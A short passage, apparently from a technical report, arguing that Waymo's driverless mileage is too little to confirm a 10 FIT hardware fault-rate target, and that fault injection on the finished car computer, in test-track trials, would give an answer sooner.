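These statements all describe the design, and none gives the share of injected faults that the computer detects or the time it takes to switch over. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are evidence about the car as a whole, but they are too few to confirm a target of 10 FIT. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, they amount to 8 million hours. Even if no hardware fault caused a hazard in that time, the data would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 375 FIT.

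The hardware also keeps changing, so miles driven with older computers are weaker evidence about newer ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute*, reports that Waymo has chosen AMD processors for perception, planning and real-time control. Fault injection on the finished computer would give an answer much sooner than accumulating miles. Engineers could corrupt one half of the computer while the car drives on a test track, then measure how often the other half takes over and how far the car has moved by then.
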